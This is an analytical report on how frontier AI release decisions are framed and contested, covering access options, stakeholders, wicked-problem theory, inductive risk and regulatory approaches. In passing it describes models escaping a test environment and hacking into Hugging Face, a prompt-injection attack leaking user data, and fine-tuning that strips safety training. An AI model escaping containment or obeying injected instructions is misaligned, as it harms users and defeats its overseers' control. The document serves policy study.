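# Framing and making contested decisions on the release of frontier AI models

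## What is decided when a model is released, and who is affected

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. It can write software, summarise research papers, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. Each time a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google finishes a new frontier model, it must make a release decision, which settles whether people outside the company may use the model and on what terms. People disagree about these decisions partly because the abilities that customers pay for can also do damage. For example, a model that helps a hospital find a flaw in its software can also help an extortionist find it.

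*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier" more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The two definitions cover mostly the same models, but the one based on capability alone has the advantage of leaving open whether a given model is dangerous, which is often what is in dispute.

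### Weights, APIs and deployment

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce them. During pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training, called fine-tuning, then shapes the model for particular uses and can teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which costs far less. They can also fine-tune the copy so that it no longer refuses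 harmful requests.

Most customers use a model without having its weights, through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can then monitor use, block an abusive customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes open weights, which anyone may download, permanently gives up these powers over every copy.

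Deployment means putting a model to real use, which can happen entirely inside the company that built it. Release means making the model available, in any form, to people outside the company. Not everyone makes this distinction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that "deploy" can in most cases cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. A company that says it has not deployed a model may therefore mean only that it has not released it.

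A company may also use a model heavily while withholding it from the public, and the version its employees use may differ from the one customers get. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), customers typically receive a model that refuses harmful requests, behind content filters and metered access, while employees may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The company may also let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but they learn about an internal one only what the company discloses. Internal use also affects later releases, because developers use their models to build the next ones. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's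 codebase, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

### The choices inside one release

A developer can release a model's weights, architecture, code or training data, and for each of these it can choose who receives what, when and how. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, rejects the view, often found in public argument, that release is a contest between "open" and "closed" models.

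One decision is whether to give access to a few approved organisations, paying customers or everyone. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and chose a limited release, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Developers also decide the form of access, which ranges from a chat window to a downloadable file. Some let API customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, but this can still weaken its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a fine-tuning API to remove a closed model's safety training.

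The form of release limits which safeguards will work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models combine training interventions with content classifiers, which screen for harmful material, and enforcement of their usage rules. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines can leave out the classifiers, and no developer monitors their use to enforce the rules.

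Developers also decide when to release a model, and waiting can reduce their lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog article from Tech Trenches, quotes a later post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the wait had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group and widening access as evidence comes in.

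Finally, the developer decides what to disclose about the model's training, tests and known failures. Withholding this information can protect legitimate trade secrets, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but it also makes the model harder to study independently.

The label "open" does not show how these choices combine. Bateman and colleagues contrast two examples. The first is a downloadable model with a generous licence, but it is poorly documented and has little ability outside English. The second is a closed model from a transparently governed non-profit that gives free support to users in low-income countries. The choices also differ in how far a developer can correct a mistake, since it can admit more users or tighten a filter later but cannot recall published weights.

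### The parties and their stakes

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) assigns the field's unsolved problems to developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and third-party evaluators. These parties all have a professional role, but people without one also stand to gain or lose from a release.

The developer has the most direct control because it holds the weights and sets the release date. It stands to earn revenue and keep its lead over competitors. A delay can erase that lead, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private.

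The developer's staff know the unreleased models best, and some of them are alarmed. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models internal and even whether to train new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anonymous accounts cannot show how common these views are. Staff can argue internally, talk to reporters or leave, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some of them as whistleblowers.

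Investors want growth, and they affect release decisions through the price of capital. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day before settling near $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. When Anthropic announced a training delay eleven days after the listing, the shares rose by about 7 per cent. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

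While a developer delays a release, rivals can win customers, and they can make the delay pointless by releasing a comparable model. Companies' interests also differ by business model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* records that Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, favour open weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that competition can also spread good practice, because companies copy safety measures that help a competitor to recruit. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also draws others into the race for more powerful AI.

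Governments are responsible for public safety and also want the economic benefits. They can attach conditions to a release or forbid it where the law allows, but Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently verify which systems a company runs internally. Legislators disagree on what to ask for. In the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would go well beyond conditions on release.

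Outside evaluators test models and check developers' claims. They need access, which the developer usually controls, and independence, so that their findings are credible. They can rarely stop a release, but a bad finding makes the release harder to defend. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

Business users build products on these models and want them to be capable, affordable and dependable. They influence developers mainly by choosing where to spend their money. Some particularly want open-weight models, which they can run on their own premises when data must not leave the building or the internet connection is poor, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains.

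People who defend computer systems want strong models before attackers get them. Open weights let them inspect and adapt a model on their own infrastructure and depend less on a few suppliers. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it regards that number as typical of what AI-driven searches now uncover across the industry. If so, a defender without access to a comparable model is probably leaving many issues unfixed. Defenders can lobby for early access to models and report what they find with them.

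The public includes people who use AI and people who may be harmed by someone else's use of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life. Someone who loses money in an AI-assisted attack may never have agreed to any terms of service. The public can act through elections, courts and consumer choice, but mostly after the release.

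Companies in a few countries make most of the decisions, so people elsewhere face the same risks with even less say. They may also miss out on the benefits. Open weights make it easier to adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect, but Bateman and colleagues caution that the weights are of little use without computing infrastructure, training and language expertise. Foreign governments can regulate their own markets, and the United Nations has urged countries to work towards a common framework, but its appeal doesn't bind developers.

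### Three difficulties from 2023

Much of the policy debate goes back to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that three problems set frontier models apart from most other software.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The problem would remain without them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and because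 a model can gain abilities after release when users fine-tune it, connect it to tools or discover better ways to prompt it. Wide use is one of the best ways for a developer to learn what a model can do, but it also exposes people to abilities that the tests missed.

The deployment safety problem is the difficulty of controlling a model in use. Developers cannot reliably specify how a model should behave in every situation, and users keep finding prompts that defeat its refusals. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email follows them and leaks the user's data. Developers also cannot simply remove every harmful ability, because the harm often depends on context, as with persuasive text that could serve either an advertiser or a propagandist.

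The white paper described proliferation as the spread of capabilities beyond the developer's control through open publication, imitation or theft. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Theft can happen even before a model is released. The white paper estimated that imitation commonly took one to two years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the most advanced proprietary models.

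The problems make each other worse. If a developer overlooks a dangerous ability and the weights get out, discovering the mistake later does little good. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight should begin during development and continue after release. But they based their case on what future models might do, and acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those they feared. A year later, Bateman and colleagues tentatively concluded that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld.

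By late 2026, the stakes of release decisions were higher than in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI later acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Those models were unreleased, so a refusal to release them would not have prevented the incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, three weeks after releasing updates to two of its strongest. By then, the unreleased models at Anthropic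 and OpenAI were far more powerful than those on sale, according to the sources Mills interviewed. More money also depended on each release decision, and a delay could cost a company more.

To analyze a release decision, it helps to first separate the questions that experts can settle from those that depend on values, interests or authority. The next question is how each party frames the decision, because the framing determines what counts as evidence and who has to prove what. The tests come next, and then how much risk is acceptable and compared with what. The form of access depends on all of these. The last two topics are who decides, first inside companies and then in governments, and how parties who still disagree can work on a decision together.

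## Telling technical puzzles from contested questions

People who argue about a release are often arguing about several questions at once. Engineers can test whether a model breaks into a test network within ten hours, and repeat the test if they disagree about the result, but no test can settle whether a hospital should get the model a month before a bank does. When people confuse these two kinds of question, a company may present a choice about whose safety comes first as an engineering finding, and a critic may dismiss a sound measurement because it favours the company.

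### Tame problems, puzzles and messes

The best-known version of the distinction comes from urban planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) contrasted the "tame" problems that science had learned to handle with the "wicked" problems of social policy. Tame problems, such as chess problems and mathematical proofs, can be very hard, but everyone agrees on the task and can recognise a solution. "Wicked" here means resistant to solution, not evil. Rittel and Webber thought that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail, partly because nobody can describe a policy problem definitively. They also held that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity.

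The management theorist Russell Ackoff used the word "mess" for a system of interacting problems. Head (2019), in *Forty years of wicked problems literature*, quotes his 1974 warning that people can seldom solve a mess by solving each of its problems independently. Michael Pidd, a writer on operational research, later built on Ackoff's work with a scale that runs from puzzles to problems to messes. In a puzzle, people agree on the formulation and on what would count as the answer. In a problem, they agree on the formulation but can argue about the solution, and in a mess they argue about both.

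In a release decision, measuring how fast a content filter responds is a puzzle. Designing a scheme to vet customers is a problem, because people who all want to keep impostors out may still prefer different schemes. The decision as a whole is a mess, because its parts affect each other. For example, stricter vetting slows defenders who want to repair their systems, which makes a later public release more dangerous.

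In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), Jerome Ravetz distinguished problems by their purpose. In a technical problem, someone has already specified a function, and the work is to find a means of performing it. A practical problem starts from a human purpose, such as public health, and people still have to work out what would serve it. Protecting the public from chemical attack is a practical problem, while building a classifier that catches 99 per cent of requests for nerve-agent recipes is a technical one. Engineers could succeed completely in building the classifier and still do very little to protect the public.

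None of this separates ignorance from disagreement, which can occur without each other. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, sorts problems into four quadrants: tame, value-contested, knowledge-deficient and fully wicked. The paper is about climate and biodiversity, but the grid carries over to AI releases:

| | People agree on values | People disagree on values |
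|---|---|---|
| **The facts are fairly certain** | Tame: can the model complete a set exercise? | Value-contested: do hospitals or banks get it first? |
| **The facts are uncertain** | Knowledge-deficient: how soon will criminals get round a new safeguard? | Fully wicked: should the developer publish the weights of its strongest model? |

Pérez-Ortiz recommends a different approach for each quadrant. Where values conflict, analysts should map the system and show which options trade one goal for another. Where knowledge is missing, they should look for plans that work in many possible futures. Fully wicked problems also call for monitoring and for decisions that people can revise.

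Research can reduce uncertainty about facts without resolving a conflict of values. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examined three disputes in which scientific knowledge is central: climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing. It concluded that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve a wicked problem. Objections to a model's release may therefore persist even if the developer answers each one with another benchmark result.

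### Ten properties, applied to a release

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Doker (2025) mapped artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, onto all ten. A single model release is much narrower, so the properties are more likely to fit it poorly.

Like a wicked problem, a decision about releasing a frontier model has no definitive formulation. A sales team asks when the model will be ready, a security agency asks who could misuse it, and a hospital asks how soon it can use the model to check its own software. They need different information, and no neutral list of facts would serve them all.

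Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Another week of tests could always reveal another ability in a model, so developers often stop testing only because the launch date has arrived.

Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false. This applies to the decision whether to release a model, but some parts of that decision are factual questions. For example, the claim that a filter blocked 94 of 100 given requests is either true or false.

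Rittel and Webber also wrote that a solution to a wicked problem has no immediate and no ultimate test. Harm from a release may appear years later. If a company withholds a model, nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened or the flaws that defenders would have found. Bateman and colleagues found no clear mistakes among major companies' open releases in 2024, but that finding could only be provisional.

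People can explain a wicked problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. For example, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Someone who blames the environment will ask for better isolation, someone who blames the training will want to change or halt it, and someone who blames weak oversight will want outside evaluators on site. Investigators may rule out some explanations, but several can be true at once.

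Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another problem. The pressure to release early is partly a symptom of competition between developers, and the danger of a model that finds software flaws is partly a symptom of badly maintained software. A developer acting alone cannot fix either the competition or the software. Delaying a release gives others time to repair their systems, but they may not do so.

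The last property that fits is that planners have "no right to be wrong". A scientist whose hypothesis fails has done nothing wrong, but a planner is responsible for how a plan affects people. Developers have the same responsibility, at least morally, because people who could lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud never agreed to take that risk.

The claim that every wicked problem is essentially unique fits release decisions less well. Successive models from one company share training methods, tests and customers, so much of the experience from one release carries over. Still, a single new ability can make the last release a poor guide to the next.

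The main access options, from internal use to published weights, are few and familiar to everyone involved, though a developer can combine them with many different dates, safeguards and prices. They therefore fit badly with the claim that nobody can list the possible solutions to a wicked problem.

Rittel and Webber also called every solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot operation", because planners get no chance to learn by trial and error. They can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Published weights are similarly hard to take back, whereas a developer can withdraw API access. Withdrawal stops further use through the API, although attackers keep the flaws they have found and competitors keep the outputs they have collected. A company's choice of how to release a model therefore partly determines how wicked its problem will be.

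The properties are more useful for finding which part of a decision is causing the trouble than for adding up verdicts to declare a release wicked or not. *The wicked, wicked problems*, a critique of the concept, objects that several of the criteria are vague, so that all societal problems are wicked on a broad reading and almost none are on a narrow one. For example, no API release has the one-shot property on a strict reading, but every API release has it if lasting side effects count.

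### Whether deployment as a whole is wicked

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss AI agents that plan and carry out actions for a user. They suggest that deploying such agents for broad benefit can be viewed as a wicked problem. By this they mean that nobody can foresee the solutions, so people have to find them iteratively, using data from the solutions they have already tried.

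People should be sceptical of safety claims made before deployment, because small controlled experiments cannot reproduce effects across a whole society. Researchers should measure those effects continuously, including the effects on people who don't use AI assistants, and revise their measures as they learn. Regulators may also need the power to make a developer roll back a deployment, much as aircraft manufacturers have to recall faulty products.

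This departs from Rittel and Webber, who denied that planners can learn by trial and error. Gabriel and colleagues recognize the danger and cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know little about its effects, and has become entrenched by the time they know more. They propose careful trial and error, but this relies partly on roll-back, which is possible only while the developer controls access. A developer that intends to publish weights would have to learn beforehand, for example during a period of API access.

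Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) seem to take the opposite view in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They reviewed research on ten goals for AI, among them reliable systems, socially responsible deployment and sound governance, and claimed that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the problems are not wicked. They separate facts from values and argue that a largely factual question should have a near-optimal solution once people agree on a loss function, a rule that scores how bad each possible outcome is. Their example of a problem that isn't wicked is city plumbing, because engineers understand the approaches well. An urban transit system requires many more choices, each with good and bad consequences.

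The two positions differ little on deployment as a whole. Leech and colleagues concede that goals that directly invoke human values, including responsible deployment and governance, are "better candidates" for wickedness. People judge solutions to such problems by their own values. For example, a technology that helps voters control their government is progress only for those who prefer democracy.

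The useful part of their argument concerns the precise versions of such questions. Whether a model is too dangerous to release may well be a wicked problem, but whether it completes at least three of ten specified attack exercises, with eight hours for each, is not. Head objects that nobody can properly tame a wicked problem by breaking it into a series of small projects. That applies here, because a company could report precise results for all ten exercises without anyone asking whether they resemble what a real attacker would do. This is a good reason to keep asking the original question, but not a reason to leave the precise ones unanswered.

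Another option is to stop asking for a yes-or-no answer. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (Alford and Head, 2017) distinguishes types of problem and proposes different kinds of collaboration for each. According to a summary by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, Alford and Head were responding to people who treated all wicked problems as equally wicked and applied one approach to all of them. They also propose a lower standard of success, which is to make progress on such problems or manage them better, since "solving" them is impossible and perhaps unnecessary. Two parties who still disagree about publishing a model's weights could make progress by agreeing on what the model can do and on six months of restricted access.

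### Four tests for sorting questions

It is hard to say how wicked an entire release decision is, and much easier to examine one sub-question at a time. A group can write each one down and ask:

1. Do the parties agree on the formulation, including the key terms?
2. Do they agree on what observation or calculation would answer it?
3. Is there a point at which the work stops?
4. Would each party accept the result if it went against them?

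If every answer is yes, the question is a puzzle and the group can hand it to experts. A "no" shows where the disagreement lies, and sometimes the parties can resolve it by rewording the question.

"Is the model safe?" has no agreed formulation. One person may mean that the model refuses harmful requests, and another that it won't act against its developer. People can also agree on a formulation but not on a test. Everyone may understand what it means for a model to help a novice grow a pathogen, yet some will doubt that a multiple-choice exam can show it. Finding every way to defeat a safeguard has no stopping point, but having 20 specialists try for 200 hours and report what they find does.

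Before the work begins, a group should ask whether each party will accept the result, because afterwards the losing side has a motive to look for faults. Accepting a result means accepting it as the answer to the technical question, and doesn't commit anyone to a view on the release. It also helps to ask each party what it would do given either result. If the developer would release the model and its critics would oppose the release whatever the result, the puzzle may be sound but have no bearing on their dispute.

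People can abuse the procedure. A group can easily get four yeses by leaving out everyone who would object, as when a developer and its contractor agree on an exercise that outside researchers consider far too easy. The parties therefore have to include people with a serious stake in the answer, or someone who can speak for them. Someone can also reject every proposed test to prolong a dispute. Head observes that some political leaders would rather intensify a conflict than resolve the problem behind it. The best response is to ask the objector what result would change their mind. If they cannot name one, more evidence is unlikely to help.

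The table below applies the tests to eleven sub-questions. The entries are judgements about how the parties to a typical release in late 2026 would answer, but a particular group might answer differently.

| Sub-question | Agreed formulation? | Agreed test of success? | Stopping point? | Would opponents accept the result? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model complete a set attack exercise? | Yes | Yes: it reaches the target or it doesn't | Yes: a fixed number of runs | Yes | Puzzle |
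| Can a model that is already public complete the same exercise? | Yes | Yes: the same exercise | Yes | Yes | Puzzle |
| How often does a safeguard fail on an agreed set of requests? | Yes, once they define failure | Yes | Yes: the end of the set | Mostly | Puzzle |
| When will a rival release a comparable model? | Yes, once they define "comparable" | Yes: wait and see | Yes: the day it happens | Yes, but too late to help | Puzzle |
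| How often will a safeguard fail after release? | Yes | No: attackers adapt | No | Partly | Mixed |
| How much does the model help a novice with dangerous laboratory work? | Partly | Partly: harmless tasks have to stand in for dangerous ones | Yes: a fixed number of participants | Partly | Mixed |
| How long do defenders need? | No: which defenders? | Partly: repair times | No | Partly | Mixed |
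| Who gets early access? | No | No | No | No | Contested |
| How much added risk is acceptable? | No | No | No | No | Contested |
| Does a rival's conduct justify release? | No | No | No | No | Contested |
| Should the company decide alone? | Yes | No | No | No | Contested |

The tests don't measure how difficult a question is. The date of a rival's release is a technical puzzle because the answer will eventually be known, but a developer has to decide before then and must rely on a forecast.

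A group can often split a mixed question, such as how much time defenders need before a release, into a technical part and a contested part. Researchers can measure how many days software suppliers take to repair a flaw and how many days their customers take to install the repair. If most banks are protected after 30 days but small clinics, which rarely update their systems, need 300, the group must still decide whether to wait for the clinics. The repair times don't determine how to weigh a clinic's patients against everyone who would benefit from an earlier release.

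Some contested questions also contain a technical puzzle. A developer allocating early access can check whether applicants are who they claim to be and which of them maintain software that many others depend on. It must then rank people's claims to access, and as Rittel and Webber pointed out, equity has no objective definition. Anyone can check whether a rival has released a comparable model, but whether that justifies a release is a question of moral responsibility. Some people think a developer may do what adds little to the total harm, while others think each developer is responsible for its own conduct whatever its rivals do. Measuring the rival's model can't settle which view is right, though structured discussion may at least help the parties see what they disagree about.

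### Inductive risk and the choice of an error rate

Philosophers of science have an objection that applies even to the clearest puzzles in the table. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

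Suppose the parties agree that a safeguard passes if its true failure rate is below 1.2 per cent. Testers draw 300 requests at random from an agreed set, and the safeguard blocks all of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.0 per cent, so the safeguard passes at 95 per cent confidence. It falls to 1 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent, so the same safeguard fails at 99 per cent confidence. The data cannot show which confidence level is right. People who mostly fear a harmful release will want 99 per cent, while 95 per cent will satisfy those more worried about needless delay.

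People who agree on the facts can also reach opposite decisions about release. Let *p* now be the probability that a release causes a serious harm of size *H*, and let *B* be the loss from withholding a model that would have been harmless. On average, releasing the model is better if *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *H*). Someone who considers the harm nine times as bad as the loss will release the model if the probability is below 10 per cent. Someone who considers it 99 times as bad will release it only if the probability is below 1 per cent. If both estimate the probability at 5 per cent, the first will release the model and the second will withhold it.

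Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right.

Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that such choices also arise much earlier in research. Her main case was the study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks overstating the chemical's danger, while not counting them risks missing a cause of cancer. People who grade a safeguard make similar judgements. If a model describes a harmful procedure correctly except for one wrong step,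 for example, the grader must decide whether the safeguard has failed. Graders may make hundreds of such decisions before anyone calculates a failure rate.

A better reply than Jeffrey's is to concede that there is a value choice and then decide who makes it, and when. People with the authority to weigh the two kinds of error can set the pass mark, the level of confidence and the grading rules before the tests start, and publish them. The testers are then left with a puzzle, because anyone can check whether they followed the rules. Leech and colleagues take the same approach when they assume that people agree on a loss function. Setting the rules in advance doesn't make the value choice easier, and the parties may fight over the pass mark as bitterly as they would have fought over the release. But they will at least do so openly, and the testers won't have settled the question for them through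 a choice of method that few outsiders notice.

Some answers will still not clearly fit the rules, however carefully the parties write them. Testers can grade these doubtful cases both strictly and leniently and report the two failure rates. If the safeguard passes under both gradings, the doubtful cases don't affect the result. If it passes only under the lenient one, the testers should return the question to the people who set the rules.

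## Competing ways to frame the decision

Somebody has to propose a question before a group can check whether everyone agrees on it. That person frames the decision, because how they pose it determines what people compare, what counts as evidence, who must prove what, and what happens if nobody proves anything.

People debating a release rarely say what they are comparing it with, though the choice affects which evidence they look for. The alternative could be no release, a release six months later, or a world in which a competitor sells much the same model. Someone who has the competitor in mind will look for evidence about the competitor and may take little interest in the model's own test results.

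The burden of proof falls on whoever has to produce the evidence. The default is what happens if they don't produce enough. Usually the party that wants to depart from the default carries the burden, but a rule can place it on the party that the default favors. For example, a law might require a developer to submit evidence of safety, then allow the release unless a regulator objects within 30 days. A weak case would still succeed if the regulator lacked the staff to object in time. Defaults matter a great deal for frontier models because the evidence is often inconclusive, and the default then determines the outcome.

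Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, finds software flaws far better than its predecessors. Anthropic says it has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across critical infrastructure. The company attributes this to the model's general skill with code, so removing the dangerous ability to find flaws would probably make the model worse at coding. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. People can accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether Anthropic made the right choice, because they frame the decision differently.

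### Openness against control

People who favour openness want anyone to be able to download, study and adapt a model, and they expect those who would restrict it to show that it does serious harm. They have a good precedent in encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals might use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how the government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

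People who favour control answer that nobody can recall published weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers keep an advanced model's weights private by default and publish them only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

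An argument in these terms about Mythos Preview would be about whether to publish its weights, which Anthropic was never likely to do because it sells access to closed models. The argument would not address Anthropic's actual decision about who should get the model first.

Bateman and colleagues made a similar complaint about the whole debate in a statement from a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held in Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024. The participants listed seven points of emerging consensus and seventeen open questions. The first point was that it is "no longer accurate or productive" to pit a "pro-open" camp against an "anti-open" one. Several large developers were already publishing some models and keeping others closed. "Openness" also covers several aims that can conflict, since published weights help independent researchers fix a model's faults but also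 help criminals.

The participants concluded that the practical question is where to draw the line in specific cases. They accepted a wide range of release strategies for the models of the time. For a small number of riskier models, they recommended "precautionary friction", such as a staged release or access only for particular purposes.

The participants largely accepted the objection that publishing weights remains an irreversible yes-or-no choice, however many other release options exist, and they said it still deserves special attention. But they didn't settle what a developer must prove before it can release weights without added friction, or who should judge the proof. People who agree to drop the labels "open" and "closed" can still disagree about both questions.

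### Product safety

In most industries, a company that wants to sell a dangerous product must first show that it is safe enough. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order to apply this requirement to AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted new models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before their release. The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) approves medicines in the US.

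The fullest case for this approach is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. It recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with third-party audits. Developers and hosting platforms would also have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. Anthropic accepts part of the principle. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

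Approval works because it comes when the company most wants something from the regulator. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* explains that much of the FDA's power lies in this gatekeeping, and that it has much less once a drug is on sale. The FDA and the manufacturer agree beforehand on "end points", the outcomes a trial will measure. If the outcome that matters takes years to appear, they may agree on a substitute, such as a smaller tumour instead of lasting remission.

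An AI developer could meet its burden of proof with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already prepare safety cases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the shift from finding failures afterwards to proving safety beforehand, but says governments would need enough expertise to check the industry's claims.

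The comparison with medicine is weakest for general-purpose models. Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, while Mythos Preview has uses across many kinds of software. The AI Now Institute itself doubts that the FDA's method suits general-purpose models, because nobody knows their full range of uses. A drug also mainly endangers the patient who takes it, whereas the people most at risk from Mythos Preview are those whose software it could attack, and they may never be Anthropic's customers. An article in Lawfare points out that a focus on sale can also leave out a model's use inside the company that developed it.

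Opponents of requiring approval object mainly to the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials get blamed when an approved drug harms someone, but not when people die waiting for a good one. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to reach approval, but many AI models are obsolete after 10 to 15 months.

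Supporters can reply that an approval process doesn't have to be equally demanding for every product. The AI Now Institute thinks flexible end points would let a regulator match the tests to the use, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies. The beta blocker example shows that a regulator can err by waiting, which is a reason to consider the harm from delay in each decision, but it doesn't show that waiting is always the worse mistake. Approval also follows a known procedure. The Cato Institute (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but it also objects to case-by-case White House review because companies have no clear standard for what would make a model safe.

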